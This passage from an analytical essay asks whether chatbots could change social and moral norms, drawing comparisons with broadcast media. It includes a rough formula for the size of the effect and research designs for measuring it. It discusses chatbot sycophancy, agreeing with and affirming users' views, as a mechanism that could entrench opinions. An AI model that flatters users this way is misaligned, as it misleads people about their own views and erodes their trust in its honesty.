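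Klapper attributed the media's minimal effects partly to people choosing messages they already agreed with. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with its users without their having to seek out agreement. In this respect, the broadcast evidence suggests that a chatbot would have a weaker effect on which views people hold and a stronger one on how confidently they hold them. In Burkina Faso, local stations that let callers condemn family planning seem to have strengthened the norm against it, and a chatbot that agreed with everyone could do something similar in private. If it kept calling someone's unusual opinion reasonable, that person might also start to think that most people share it, although none of these studies tested this.

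Sycophancy makes the values a chatbot expresses less consistent, because expressing the same values to every user means contradicting many of them. A chatbot that never contradicted anyone would have no overall lean. Reducing sycophancy may be good for the individual user, but it may also make a chatbot more like a broadcaster, which sends everyone the same message.

### Repeated use and sudden updates

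Repetition helped broadcasters, and people return to chatbots often. Between June 2025 and May 2026, visits to AI websites grew by 70 percent and the number of visitors by 57 percent, according to Similarweb, so the average visitor made about 8 percent more visits. But a radio serial returned to the same theme every week, while a chatbot user may ask about a rash, then a job offer, then a quarrel with a sister. Effects can build up only if all these answers express the same value and the user absorbs it, so it is unknown whether repeated use makes the effect stronger. People who use a chatbot as a companion may be the most like a serial's regular audience. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people who treated ChatGPT as a companion often talked to it about their mental health, which suggests they trust it more than people trust an assistant that drafts emails.

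Globo took two decades to extend its signal across Brazil, whereas a company can change the advice a chatbot gives all its users in a day by replacing the model. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in the feedback that Claude users sent between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. They do not claim the models caused the rise, because the people who sent feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

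An update that gave a chatbot a new leaning would reach all its users at once, but the next version could reverse it before any norm had time to change. Mediaset and West German television each had years to affect their audiences. Nothing in the broadcast record closely resembles such an update, so its effect is unknown.

### How large could the effect be?

Suppose half of a country's adults hold one view on a moral question, such as whether grown children must support their parents, and half hold the other. A rough estimate of the share of all adults whose view a chatbot changes in a year, after subtracting those it moves the opposite way, is

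reach × relevant exposure × persuasion rate × net lean × ½

The ½ is there because only half of the people can move in the direction the chatbot favours. Reach is the share of adults who use the chatbot every week. Relevant exposure is the share of those users who discuss the question with it during the year. All the numbers in this table are assumptions except the low figure for reach, which is OpenAI's 1.2 billion users divided by the world's roughly 6 billion adults.

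| Number | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this number changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.025 to 0.075 points |
| Relevant exposure | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0.005 to 0.2 points |
| Persuasion rate | 1% | 5% | 15% | 0.01 to 0.15 points |
| Net lean | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.01 to 0.09 points |

The usage figures are a rough guide to exposure. A user with 51 sessions a month has about 610 a year and would ask for personal guidance in 5 to 37 of them, depending on whether WildChat or Claude is more typical. If one in 100 of those guidance sessions concerned this question, which is a guess, between one in 20 and one in three users would raise it within a year. The high persuasion rate is close to that of the New Haven canvassers, who were trying to persuade people. The low rate allows for a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade and for effects that fade.

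With the middle numbers, the change is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05 percentage points a year. Even if none of it faded, that would add up to 1 point in twenty years. Using all the low numbers gives practically zero, and using all the high ones gives 1.6 points a year, about the pace at which American support for same-sex marriage rose between 1988 and 2016.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result, and the input whose true value is least certain matters most. Exposure varies here by a factor of 40, the persuasion rate by 15, net lean by 9 and reach by only 3. What people ask about, and whether the answers agree with one another, therefore matter more than the number of users, which companies announce.

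The calculation could be too low for two reasons. It counts only conversations about the question itself, while a chatbot's values might also come through in the essays, emails and stories it drafts, as happened with Jakesch's writing assistant. If every user met the leaning in this way, a persuasion rate of 0.5 percent would be enough to produce the middle result. The calculation also ignores people who change their minds because others did. It could be too high because it assumes that the chatbot replaces no other source of advice. If users would otherwise have asked a friend with the same views, the chatbot's effect is smaller. Anthropic points out that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead.

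### Measuring an influence that arrives everywhere

Chatbots became available in most countries at almost the same time, so researchers face the same difficulty as those who studied *16 and Pregnant*. They need to find people who had less access to chatbots, or got different answers from them, for reasons unrelated to those people's views.

National blocks are one source of such differences. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions that made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools to get around the block rose. Four weeks was long enough to measure changes in output, but norms would hardly have begun to change. Blocks that last for years would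 give norms time to change, but the governments that impose them usually restrict other media too, and local chatbots replace the blocked ones.

Outages are shorter still, but they could help with the question Anthropic raises by showing whether people who cannot reach a chatbot ask someone else, wait or decide alone. That would improve the estimate of what chatbots replace, but it would not measure any change in norms.

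Model updates happen on known dates, and different companies rarely release them on the same day. Researchers could interview users of several chatbots every week and use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in opinion among users of the updated model with the change among users of the others. They would have to show that the groups' opinions were moving in parallel before the update, which may be hard because people who choose Claude may differ from people who choose ChatGPT. A company could avoid this problem by releasing the new version in randomly chosen regions first.

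Differences in a chatbot's quality between languages resemble the hills in the terrain design. A model may give fuller or more natural answers in English than in Urdu, and nobody chooses a mother tongue for that reason. But people who speak different languages also differ in religion, income and the media they follow, so a simple comparison between them would mislead. Researchers can make a better comparison when an update greatly improves a model in one language in a country where several are spoken, because they can then compare changes across language groups within that country. Personal conversations are a good place to look because fewer of them are in English. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian data, 89 percent of conversations that asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, against 69 percent of the expressive ones.

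Random assignment is still the surest method. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite Phang, Lampe and colleagues' (2025) randomised trial of emotional conversations with chatbots, but it studied users' well-being, not their norms. If researchers gave a chatbot to a random half of participants and kept it from the rest, the halves would differ by 0.125 percentage points after a year under the table's middle numbers. Detecting that difference with the usual 80 percent power would take about 2.5 million people in each half. Under the high numbers, the difference would be 2.7 points, and about 5,400 people in each half would be enough. An ordinary trial could therefore rule out the largest effects but not moderate ones.

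Randomly assigning whole towns, as the radio trials did, would capture changes that spread between neighbours, but it would require even more people. Researchers could reduce that number somewhat by randomising the chatbot's answers, rather than access to it, on one subject that participants had agreed to discuss regularly. To tell whether a norm had changed, they would also need to ask each participant how many people nearby hold the same view.
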